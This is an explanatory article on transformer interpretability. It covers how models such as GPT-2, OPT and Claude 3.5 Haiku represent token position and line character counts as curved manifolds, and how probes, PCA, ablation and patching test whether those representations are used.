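# How transformers represent position and remaining distance, and whether different models do it the same way

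## What position and remaining distance mean inside a transformer

Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. They read text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), each represented by a number from a fixed vocabulary, and predict the next token. Much ordinary text has to keep to a length. Source code and old emails wrap at a set width, and a user may ask for a sentence of exactly twelve words. To continue such text correctly, a model needs some internal record of where it is and how much room is left. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have looked for that record in several models. They have often found it in a similar form, as a curve that runs through a few dimensions of the network's internal activity. It is harder to tell whether different models therefore solve the problem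 in the same way, because the answer depends on distinctions that are easiest to see in a small example.

### The line-breaking problem

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) studies Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this example, the text wraps at 50 characters, and its last, unfinished line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum". In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word should be "tin". Both unfinished lines end at character 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings the line to 46 characters, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51, one too many, so the correct continuation is a line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets both right.

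Unlike a person typing, the model cannot see the edge of the line coming. It receives only token numbers, and the number for "called" doesn't give the word's length, so the model must have learned token lengths during training. The prompt also doesn't state the line width, which is 50 characters. Each earlier line sets a lower limit on the width, because its last word fit, and an upper limit, because the next word did not. The first line of the prompt has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53. That line alone allows any width from 49 to 52, and at 51 or 52 "aluminum" would fit after all. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how well the model resolves such ambiguity.

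Four quantities are in play here.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value at "called" |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | How many tokens precede the current one in the whole text | Depends on how the text splits into tokens |
| Character count | Characters since the last line break, including the current token | 42 |
| Target length | The length at which the line, sentence or string should end; for wrapped text, the line width | 50 |
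| Remaining distance | Target length minus current position | 8 |

Token position increases throughout the text, while the character count restarts on every line. Two lines can also have the same number of tokens but very different numbers of characters, as when one has seven short words and the other seven long ones. To decide whether the next word fits, the model must compare the remaining distance with the length of that word. If 8 characters remain, "tin" fits because it needs 4, including the space before it, but "aluminum" does not because it needs 9.

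Character count and remaining distance are easy to confuse. If every line in a set of texts has the same width, the two always add up to the same number, so any method that finds one will also find the other. Researchers need texts of many different widths to tell them apart. Gurnee and colleagues report that their first attempt went badly partly because they had not yet learned to separate line width from character count, and were searching for a blend of token position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly.

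### Hidden states, layers and attention

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is its hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field:

new hidden state = old hidden state + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

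The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms each token's vector separately. The residual stream is the running sum of a token's initial vector and the outputs of the blocks so far. Anything an early layer adds to it, such as an estimate of the character count, remains available to later layers unless something cancels it.

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. A head computes a query vector from the current token's hidden state and a key vector for each earlier token. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The head rescales these dot products into weights that sum to one, and uses them to add a weighted mixture of information from the earlier tokens to the current hidden state.

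This matters for line breaking because the character count is at "called", while the evidence about the line width is at the earlier line breaks. A head can compare them if the query depends on the count, the key depends on the width, and their dot product is large for the right pairs of count and width. A set of components that carry out a computation together is a circuit.

### Reading a number that lies on a curve

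A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a quantity in hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states from many tokens whose character count is known, then fits one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum predicts the count. The usual score is R², the share of the count's variance that the probe's predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the mean.

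In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe can read the character count from the hidden state after an early layer with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not mean the hidden state moves along a single direction as the line fills up.

Suppose that a model had only two dimensions and placed the counts from 0 to 150 at even steps along a half circle of radius 1. Count 0 lies at the right end, 75 at the top and 150 at the left end. There is no ruler here. Yet the horizontal coordinate falls steadily as the count rises, and the best linear probe simply uses that coordinate. Its R² is very nearly 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. (That this almost equals the figure for Haiku is a coincidence, and Haiku's real curve is more complicated.)

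The probe's errors in this example are small on average but systematic. It predicts about 14 when the count is 0 and about 36 when the count is 42. With a true width of 50, a count of 36 would leave 14 characters, so "aluminum" would seem to fit. The probe would therefore be wrong here despite an R² of almost 0.99, although the model gets this case right.

The curve also lets the attention head compare count and width with a dot product. On the half circle, the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends only on the difference between count and width and is largest when they are equal. If the head first rotates one set of points a little, the peak moves to a chosen gap, such as five characters before the edge. If counts and widths were plain numbers on a line, the dot product would just multiply them. It would be 2,100 for count 42 and width 50 but 21,000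 for count 140 and width 150, although the remaining distances are 8 and 10. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason why a single dimension would not be enough.

The same caution applies beyond counting. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can have a high R² whether the quantity accounts for most of the variation in the hidden states or very little of it. Gurnee and Tegmark described the language model Llama 2-7b as representing time and place linearly. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved structures, or manifolds, to the same kinds of data, and linear predictors can still read the coordinates of those structures. A linear probe alone therefore can't show whether a representation is straight or curved.

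To see the shape, researchers usually compute the mean hidden state of all tokens with a character count of 1, then of all tokens with a count of 2, and so on. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these means vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. In the half-circle example, the first direction accounts for about 84 per cent of the variance and the second for about 16 per cent. Plotting the means along these two directions shows the arc that the probe did not capture.

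Such plots can be misleading. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn neuroscientists that PCA optimises a statistical property of the data, and that the simple pattern it produces may suggest the wrong explanation. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that a tidy curve of averages does not show that individual tokens lie near it. If the tokens at count 42 fell into two separate clumps, their average would lie in the empty space between them.

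Unlike probes and averages, sparse autoencoders don't require the researcher to name the quantity in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximately rebuilds any hidden state from a few of them at a time. Crosscoders extend this to several layers at once. Each direction in the dictionary is called a sparse feature, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text on which it is active. When a model represents a quantity along a curve, each feature tends to cover one stretch of the curve. For example, one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active at roughly characters 35 to 55 of a line.

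### Readable is not the same as used

None of these methods shows that the model uses the information a researcher finds. A model might keep a character count at every token of a paragraph that needs no line breaks. A probe would detect the count even though it had no effect on the output.

A probe may also succeed by detecting a correlated property instead of the one it is meant to measure. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which can do well by detecting which word is present, since most words belong mainly to one category. Similarly, a probe for character count might rely on the number of tokens since the line break.

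Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear instance of the gap in a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. They trained it to count simple black shapes. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that patch's hidden state with one from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same replacement could change the answer from one to two. Probing can therefore mislead in both directions, though a single small model tested on artificial images is little evidence of how common the gap is.

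*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. In one condition, when a language model had given the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. One way is ablation, which removes a component, or a set of directions in the hidden state, and measures what the model can no longer do. For a single direction *w*, this means subtracting from the hidden state *h* the part that lies along *w*:

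h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this use of probes to Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 removed the information a probe had found and observed how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy in decoding a property poorly predicted how much the task depended on that property.

Ablation can also mislead. If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues stress, so a null result does not prove that the information was unused. This can happen even in two dimensions, as on the half circle. After the horizontal direction is removed, no linear probe can read the count, but the height still separates count 42 from count 75, though no longer from 108. If the model does fail, the cause may be the loss of other information that the removed directions carried.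 A reasonable check is to compare the result with removing the same number of random directions, and to see whether the damage falls mainly where the quantity matters, which for wrapped text means at the line breaks.

In patching, the researcher replaces a hidden state, or part of one, with material from another run and checks whether the output changes as expected. In the aluminum prompt, the researcher can subtract the average hidden state for count 42 from the hidden state at "called" and add the average for count 30. If the model relies on this representation, it should now behave as if 20 characters were left, and "aluminum" should become more likely than a line break. This result would be more informative than a drop in performance after deleting the value, because the researcher can predict from the theory which way the output should move.

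### The question of sameness

The universality hypothesis is the idea that separately trained networks develop the same internal parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called the claim speculative, and their evidence was anecdotal and came from image models. They wrote that a proper test would have to show that many models form the same features, not merely correlated ones, with the same pattern of weights connecting them.

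For position and remaining distance, the hypothesis involves three questions that experiments can answer separately: whether the same quantity is present in each model, whether its representation has the same shape, and whether the models use it in the same way. A probe for the quantity can score equally well on two models even if one represents the count along a line and the other along a curve. Models with identical curves may use them for different computations, or not use them at all.

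## Token position in GPT-2 and later models

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an early and clear case of a language model that lays out positions along a curve. It reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and during training it learned a separate vector for each of those 1,024 positions. Before the first layer, the model adds the two vectors that belong to a token:

initial hidden state = token vector + position vector

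GPT-2 needs the position vector because attention by itself takes no account of order. Shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the weighted mixture computed by a head with no position information. Researchers can read the position vectors directly from the model's weights, without running any text.

### A helix with about two turns

In GPT-2 small, each position vector has 768 numbers, far more than a model needs to store one integer. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to these vectors and found that three directions account for 90 per cent of their variance. Plotted along those directions, the positions form a helix from the start of the context window to its end. The plot leaves out position 0, an outlier that holds the same start marker in every prompt.

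Yedidia doesn't say how many turns the helix makes, but plots in another forum post, *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, allow an estimate. They show individual coordinates of the vectors against position. Some coordinates are nearly straight lines, and others are close to sine waves that repeat every 512 tokens, or half the window. Two such waves out of step with each other trace a circle, and the straight coordinates stretch that circle into a helix. The helix should therefore make about two turns over the full window.

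The helix also accounts for a striped pattern that people had already noticed in these vectors. Take an idealised helix in which position *n*, counted from the middle of the window, lies at

(r cos ωn, r sin ωn, an), with ω = 2π/512

The dot product of positions *m* and *n* is then r² cos ω(n − m) + a²mn. The first term depends only on the distance between the positions. It is largest for neighbours, smallest at a distance of 256, and large again at 512. A grid of the similarities between all pairs of positions therefore has light and dark bands parallel to its diagonal.

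Yedidia repeated the analysis on nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and eight gave a clear helix. The Stanford models have the same architecture as OpenAI's, but their curves are shakier and have more loops. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so positions stray from the curve, and leaving them out makes the rest much cleaner. The exception is GPT-2 XL, the largest model, whose curve looks only slightly like a helix. But Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, report the oscillating similarity in GPT-2 models of every size. The periodic part of XL's vectors may lie outside the first three principal components.

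### What GPT-2 does with its position vectors

Yedidia then replaced each group of neighbouring position vectors in GPT-2 small with their average. Averaging in groups of 5, 10 or 20 left the model's output almost unchanged, and performance broke down only with groups of about 50 or 100. This was surprising because GPT-2 small has several attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token, known as previous-token heads. These still attended to the right token when ten positions in a row had identical vectors.

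The causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, supplies the missing precision. When Yedidia stopped every fifth token from attending to the token before it in the first four layers, the most precise previous-token head, in the fifth layer, no longer attended correctly at those positions.

To see what the early layers add, Yedidia fed the model one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average hidden state, which leaves only what varies with position. After two layers, the result was again a helix. It lay in nearly the same three dimensions as the original (the angles between the two subspaces were 8, 9 and 10 degrees) but followed a different path. Blurring this second helix in groups of ten positions badly damaged the early previous-token heads.

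Yedidia's account of those heads has three steps:

1. The query points along the helix, in the direction of travel, so that among nearby tokens the later ones get higher scores.
2. The mask removes all tokens after the current one.
3. The head gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, which rules out the current token itself and leaves the previous token on top.

Such a head fails when a word occurs twice in a row, as the account predicts. The more precise head in the fifth layer mostly collects the results of these earlier heads, and blurring the second helix hardly affects it.

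These experiments show that GPT-2 small uses fine-grained position information from its hidden states, but not that it needs a helix, because averaging neighbours removes detail but keeps the overall shape.

Two proposals about why the shape might be useful remain untested. In the discussion under Yedidia's post, one reader suggested that a fixed rotation and shift moves every point on a helix the same number of steps along it, so a head could look back a set distance from anywhere in the text. This would fit the behaviour of several first-layer heads. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that their attention patterns move along with the current token and depend only weakly on what it is. But, as another reader pointed out, a straight line allows the same operation. The second proposal is that the shape might help position survive layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden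 state to a standard size before a block processes it. If position were only a length along one direction, this rescaling could erase it. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2*, found that the vectors' lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which may limit how much positional information is lost.

### Neurons that respond to position

Single neurons, the units inside an MLP block, can also encode position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for such neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models that also learns one vector per position. They recorded how often each neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code. They kept the neurons for which knowing the position helps a good deal in predicting whether the neuron is active (a mutual information above 0.05).

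Some of these neurons activate only in fixed ranges of positions, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, ten such neurons have similar patterns that are shifted relative to one another. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant. Sparse features divide up a curve in a similar way.

Neurons that switch on and off repeatedly are the most common kind of position neuron in OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models rely less on absolute position. That is plausible, but the larger models could also spread the same information over many neurons, which a search through neurons one at a time would miss. When the researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model, they found none of these neurons after 50,000 or 150,000 training batches, but some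 after 300,000.

### Models that receive no position vector

Most current models don't have a table of position vectors to plot. Designers have tried several ways of supplying order:

| Scheme | What the model receives | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors (GPT-2, OPT) | One trained vector per position | Added to the token vector |
| Sinusoidal vectors (the original transformer) | One fixed vector per position, made of sine and cosine waves | Added to the token vector |
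| ALiBi | A penalty that grows with the distance between two tokens | Attention scores |
| Rotary encoding (LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek) | A rotation whose angle grows with position | Queries and keys |
| None | Only the causal mask | Attention |

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It turns the query at position *m* by the angle mθ and the key at position *n* by nθ, with a different θ for each pair. If R(α) stands for a rotation by α, the dot product for one pair is

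R(mθ)q · R(nθ)k = q · R((n − m)θ)k

The absolute positions cancel and only the distance n − m remains. No position vector is added to the residual stream, so before the first layer a given word has the same hidden state wherever it appears. One reader of Yedidia's post plotted what seemed to be position vectors from Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M and reported that they filled all the available dimensions. Someone then pointed out that neither model has such vectors.

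Models can learn absolute position even without a position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without position encodings. The model without them reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 13.10, against 13.05 for the model with learned position vectors. A probe on its first layer predicted a token's position no better than chance, but by the middle layers a probe did about as well as on the model with learned vectors.

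Haviv and colleagues attributed this to the causal mask. Because each token can attend only to its predecessors, the model could in effect count them to infer the token's position. To test this, they trained models without a causal mask, which predict missing words from the text on both sides. Without position information, such a model had a perplexity of 147.18, compared with 4.06 with learned position vectors.

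They also shuffled the text before a chosen token, and the causal model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They take this as evidence that the model uses the position information it acquires. However, shuffling destroys word order, so the loss would also rise in a model that tracked only the relative order of words. The result doesn't show that the model uses the absolute position that the probe read.

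Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, worked out how the mask alone could supply a position. They took an untrained model with random weights and fed it random vectors. Its heads spread their attention almost evenly, so the output at position *m* is roughly an average of *m* unrelated vectors. Averages over more items vary less, and for hidden states with *d* dimensions and initial weights with standard deviation σ, the variance of each output coordinate is

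d²σ⁴ / m

The variance thus falls as the text goes on, and a later layer can in principle compute *m* from it. The signal fades quickly, with the variance dropping by 9 per cent between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.2 per cent between 500 and 501. This fits the results of Haviv and colleagues, whose probe became less accurate further into the text. Chi and colleagues found that the predicted pattern was still present in the lowest layer after training, but that higher layers departed from it.

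The mask also gives tokens near each other in the text similar hidden states, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) describes. If attention averages evenly over the tokens it can see, nearby positions average mostly the same vectors. When those vectors are unrelated and equally long, the averages at positions *m* and *n*, with *m* the smaller, have a cosine similarity of √(m/n). This is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101, and 0.5 for 100 and 400. Similarity only falls with distance, so this mechanism puts tokens in order without producing GPT-2's bands.

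A model can represent position in a way that the usual plots don't show. In the untrained model, position affects how widely the values spread around zero but not their average, so averaging hidden states over many texts would give the same point at every position, and a linear probe would find nothing. Haviv et al. and Chi et al. both used small nonlinear networks as probes, which can detect such a signal but don't reveal the shape of the representation.

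Rotary models use the same mask, so they could recover absolute position in the same way. The 2025 work on GPT-2's vectors does not show whether they would then arrange it in a curve. Gibson argues that a modern model would have the same reason to keep the length of any position vectors it builds for itself steady, but this is a conjecture.

### Different seeds and different families

Training the same model again from different random starting weights, or seeds, can show whether a mechanism is an accident of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five such versions of GPT-2 medium from Stanford. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation between its activity and that of any neuron in each of the other four models, over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the highest correlation found after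 randomly mixing the other model's neurons. A neuron counted as universal if the difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5.

Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 passed the threshold, about 1.3 per cent (the paper gives 1.23). The share was 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, a model with rotary position embeddings that the researchers compared with copies trained from other random seeds. They acknowledge that the threshold is a choice.

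Position neurons were among those that recurred, with varied patterns and mainly in the first three layers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues don't count them, and the examples they plot come from GPT-2. They found it slightly puzzling that the model has such neurons at all, since it could have put the same information into its position vectors. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five more GPT-2 models, reports that removing universal neurons significantly raises the models' loss and that those in the first layer have an especially large effect on the output. This shows that universal neurons are important as a group, but not how much the position neurons contribute.

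Two models can represent position in the same way even if few of their neurons match, so the low percentages don't mean that 98 per cent of what these models learn differs from seed to seed. For example, two models could each cover all positions with ten neurons, but with one model's ranges shifted by half a width relative to the other's. No neuron in one model would then match a neuron in the other very well. Two models could also have identical helices that point in different directions in the hidden state.

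When a position neuron or a helix recurs across seeds, chance in the starting weights is unlikely to be the cause, but the shared architecture, the shared training text or the table of 1,024 position vectors could be. Comparing model families tests more of these possible causes, and the agreement between families is weaker. Luo and Love examined other models with learned position vectors. In OPT, the 350-million-parameter model has periodic similarities like GPT-2's, but the 125-million-parameter model and the larger ones don't. In Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, the smaller models show periodicity, but in the largest they tested, similarity tends simply to fall with distance.

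Architecture alone doesn't determine the pattern either. CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on Python code, has a different periodicity, and GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience articles show only a weak decline in similarity over the first 450 positions. GPT-2's helix is therefore one possible result of training, and models with the same kind of position table often learn a different pattern.

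## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line

A table with one vector for each token position, like GPT-2's, can't supply a character count, because the count depends on how long the tokens are. To wrap text correctly, a model has to keep a running total of the token lengths since the last line break, updated at every word because the next one might not fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this total in its first few layers. Gurnee and colleagues worked out how the model represents the total and how the attention heads produce it.

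The test text was a varied collection of prose, stripped of its line breaks and wrapped again at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. Because the widths vary, the number of characters already in a line doesn't determine how many still fit. Haiku adapts to every width, and on 200 test passages it predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line. Much smaller models learn the task too. Earlier work sorted the skills of a 70-million-parameter language model into clusters and found line breaking in fixed-width text among the top 400.

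### Ten features, six dimensions, one curve

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0, and the linear probe with an R² of 0.985 reads the hidden state after layer 1, the second layer. Even with an R² this high, the typical error is about 5 characters for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150. The researchers also trained a classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts, and its root mean squared error was also 5. An estimate this rough would not be enough for the aluminum prompt, where a single character decides whether the word fits. The estimate gets sharper from layer 0 to layer 3, as the vectors that the classifiers learn for different counts become easier to tell apart.

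A crosscoder with 10 million features gave a first view of how the model stores the count. Two features were active on the word "called", one covering roughly characters 35 to 55 of a line and the other roughly 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers averaged the activity of every feature at each count, and kept those whose average changed smoothly and strongly with the count. Ten features passed. Their ranges overlap, so two or three are active at a time, and the ranges get wider towards the end of long lines. (Humans and other animals also distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones.)

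Crosscoders of three different sizes produced features with similar ranges, so the division into ten is probably not an artifact of one crosscoder. But some features mix the count with other information. Of three features that cover about characters 20 to 45, one is active at all line widths, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly when the end of the line is close.

The researchers then averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. The first six components capture 95 per cent of the variance. The averages form a helix-like curve along the first three components and a more complicated twist along the next three.

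The features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. When the researchers rebuilt each hidden state from the ten features alone and averaged the results, the new curve was close to the original, with slight kinks near the directions of the individual features.

### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether the model uses these dimensions, Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading components of the 150 averages from the hidden states at one early layer, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions. Removing the count components greatly increased the model's loss where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. The researchers think the count components probably carried little other information, because the count is present at nearly every token, which leaves little room for anything else. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*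 (2026) applies the same kind of ablation to an open model.

They also patched the count at "called" in three neighbouring early layers, replacing the average for count 42 with the average for another count *c*. They made the same change at the preceding word, "also", using a count six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. By varying *c*, they could change whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". Changing only the part of the hidden state in the six dimensions was enough.

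This is good evidence that the six dimensions hold a count that the model uses to break lines. But the substitution would work for any arrangement in which different counts have different averages, so it doesn't show that the curve has to be a helix.

### Why not a line, or 150 directions?

A straight line would need only one dimension, but the trouble with dot products is not its only problem. Neighbouring counts must be some minimum distance apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise. On a ray from the origin, count 150 would then need a vector 150 times as long as count 1. Layer normalisation makes this worse, because after the rescaling even a ray that starts away from the origin covers at most 180 degrees, which all 150 counts would have to share.

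At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others. That would take 150 dimensions and lose the order of the counts. Count 42 would be no more similar to 43 than to 150, so a small error in the estimate would produce an entirely different vector.

A curve in a few dimensions avoids both problems. All the vectors can have about the same length, with neighbouring counts similar and distant ones different. Extra dimensions make room for a longer curve. For example, compare an ordinary circle of radius 1 with a curve that places the angle θ at

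(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2

Every vector on this curve also has length 1, but the curve is √13 (about 3.6) times as long as the circle. Neighbouring points are therefore about 3.6 times as far apart, so noise is less likely to cause one to be mistaken for another.

The drawback is that some points far apart in angle are more similar than points closer together. The similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is (cos Δ + cos 5Δ)/2, which falls to about −0.10 at 36 degrees and then rises to 0.65 at 72 degrees.

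Haiku's vectors for character counts show the same pattern. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, but as the counts get further apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", after the oscillations that follow a sharp peak in signal processing. They found it in the average hidden states, the classifiers' vectors and the directions of the sparse features.

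### Where the ripples come from

A small example shows how ringing can arise when a model has fewer dimensions than it needs. Twelve points lie on a circle, and each has a vector. Ideally, each vector would have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with all the others. Twelve dimensions are easily enough to achieve this, but the vectors here have only five.

Write the desired similarities in a table of 12 rows and 12 columns. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the table's five leading eigenvectors, the patterns of 12 numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. Here these patterns are waves. Take a wave that goes through *k* full cycles around the circle, so that its value at point *j* is cos(30°*kj*). Multiplying it by the table adds half of each neighbour's value to the value at each point:

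cos(30°kj) + ½ cos(30°k(j − 1)) + ½ cos(30°k(j + 1)) = (1 + cos 30°k) cos(30°kj)

The result is the same wave, multiplied by 1 + cos 30°*k*. The corresponding sine wave gives the same factor. The factors are 2 for the constant pattern (*k* = 0), 1.87 for one cycle, 1.5 for two, 1 for three, 0.5 for four, 0.13 for five and 0 for six. The top five eigenvectors are therefore the constant pattern and the sine and cosine waves with one and two cycles. If only these remain, the similarity of two points *d* places apart is

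(2 + 3.73 cos 30°d + 3 cos 60°d) / 12

Dividing by the value at *d* = 0, so that every vector has length 1 again, gives these similarities:

| Places apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The peak is wider than it should be, and beyond it the similarity falls below zero and rises again. At three places, the terms in the brackets add up to 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. With all 12 dimensions, the waves with four cycles would add exactly 1 and bring the total to zero. Five dimensions are too few to include those waves, so the similarity stays negative.

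Gurnee and colleagues use the same construction with more points. They also get ripples from a simulation that uses no eigenvectors. It places 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the rest. When the points settle, their similarities show two rings around the central peak. In three dimensions, they settle into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Other researchers had found that shape in model representations of colours, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century.

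Both constructions use a circle, although a line of text has two ends, and both leave out the widening ranges of Haiku's features. Sines and cosines still describe the real curve quite well. They explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain the most possible.

In the sine and cosine version, a single fixed rotation slides the whole curve along itself, which matters when the model compares the count with the line width. To move every point one place along the curve, the rotation turns it by 30 degrees in the plane of the one-cycle waves and by 60 degrees in the plane of the two-cycle waves. Haiku's curve also allows such a rotation, but the curves from the simulation generally don't, so the need to pack many points into few dimensions cannot fully explain Haiku's geometry.

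### Sinusoids are easy to get

The 12-point example doesn't depend on counting characters. Whenever the similarity of two items depends only on how far apart they are, the eigenvectors are waves or close to it, and PCA will find them. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) explains that the principal components of photographs look like waves because photographs have similar statistics everywhere in the frame, and that this reveals nothing about the underlying structure of the images. The relation holds exactly only in the limit of very large signals, but *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) derives sines and cosines for a similarity that decays with distance along a segment with two ends, which is closer to a line of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives sinusoidal PCA coordinates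 for language models.

Even random steps can produce a smooth, regular curve. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied a point that takes random steps in a space with very many dimensions. Its path along the *k*-th principal component is a cosine wave with *k* half-cycles, so plotting one component against another gives a smooth curve. The *k*-th component holds a share of 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, so the first six components of a long random walk hold about 91 per cent, which is not much less than Haiku's 95 per cent.

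This has misled researchers in other fields. In population genetics, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues read gradients in the principal components of European genetic data as traces of ancient population expansions. According to *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, Novembre and Stephens later showed that similar gradients can arise just because people who live near each other tend to be more closely related. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) devised a correction for the periodic shapes that such local similarity creates. Dyer and Kording's warning about PCA comes from a similar case in neuroscience, where smooth signals produced oscillating components although nothing in the data oscillated.

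PCA would therefore give roughly this kind of smooth, twisted curve in six dimensions for almost any quantity that changes gradually. The ringing is somewhat more informative. In a random walk, the expected similarity between two points falls with distance and, if it becomes negative, stays negative. In Haiku it becomes positive again, which suggests that the model has packed many distinguishable values into a small space. But the model could do this with a count it never uses, so the evidence for a counting mechanism has to come from the interventions and from how the model builds the curve.

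### How the heads add up the line

To build the count, the model starts with the lengths of single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues looked at how tokens' initial vectors vary with length, from 1 to 14 characters. The lengths lie roughly on a circle along the first two principal components and oscillate along the third, and these three components account for 70 per cent of the variance. Some sparse features respond to short, medium or long tokens, again with overlapping ranges.

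Attention heads then combine the lengths. They affect the character count representation four times as much as the MLPs do, so the researchers left the MLPs out of their analysis.

One head could in principle count characters by itself. Suppose it gives all its attention to the last line break when the line is empty, and moves a fixed share of it, say 0.05, to each new token. The line break contributes nothing to the head's output, and each token contributes a vector in the same fixed direction, with a length proportional to its number of characters. After six tokens with 27 characters between them, the output has length 0.05 × 27 = 1.35. This works for up to 20 tokens, after which the head has no attention left to move. The output also stays on a straight ray, so it has all the disadvantages of a straight line.

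Haiku uses several heads that each do something similar over a different stretch of the line. The researchers studied five important ones in layer 0. Each head attends only to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, *s*. The line break serves as a resting point, which the field calls an attention sink. After that, the head gradually spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, up to a maximum of *r*. Since a token has about four characters on average, the amount of attention left on the line break gives a rough estimate of the count:

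- If the head attends only to the line break, it adds support for a count of about 4*s*.
- If it no longer attends to the line break at all, the line must have at least *s* + *r* tokens, and the head adds support for a count of about 4(*s* + *r*).
- In between, it mixes the two.

The head then corrects the estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

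The head L0H1 (layer 0, head 1), for example, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line. While it does, it adds to the directions for counts of 5 to 20 and subtracts from those for 30 to 80, since three or so tokens rarely take up 30 characters. By the time its attention has fully left the line break, the line has about eight tokens, or 40 characters at roughly five per token including spaces, and the head supports a count of 40 by default. It then adjusts this estimate for token length. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, it shifts support to counts of 10 to 35 and away from counts above 40. If they have five or more, it does the opposite.

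Each layer 0 head on its own moves the hidden state along a nearly straight ray, but the sum of their contributions traces a curve. The heads respond to different stretches of the line, so the sum moves mainly in one head's direction at first, then turns towards another's as the line gets longer.

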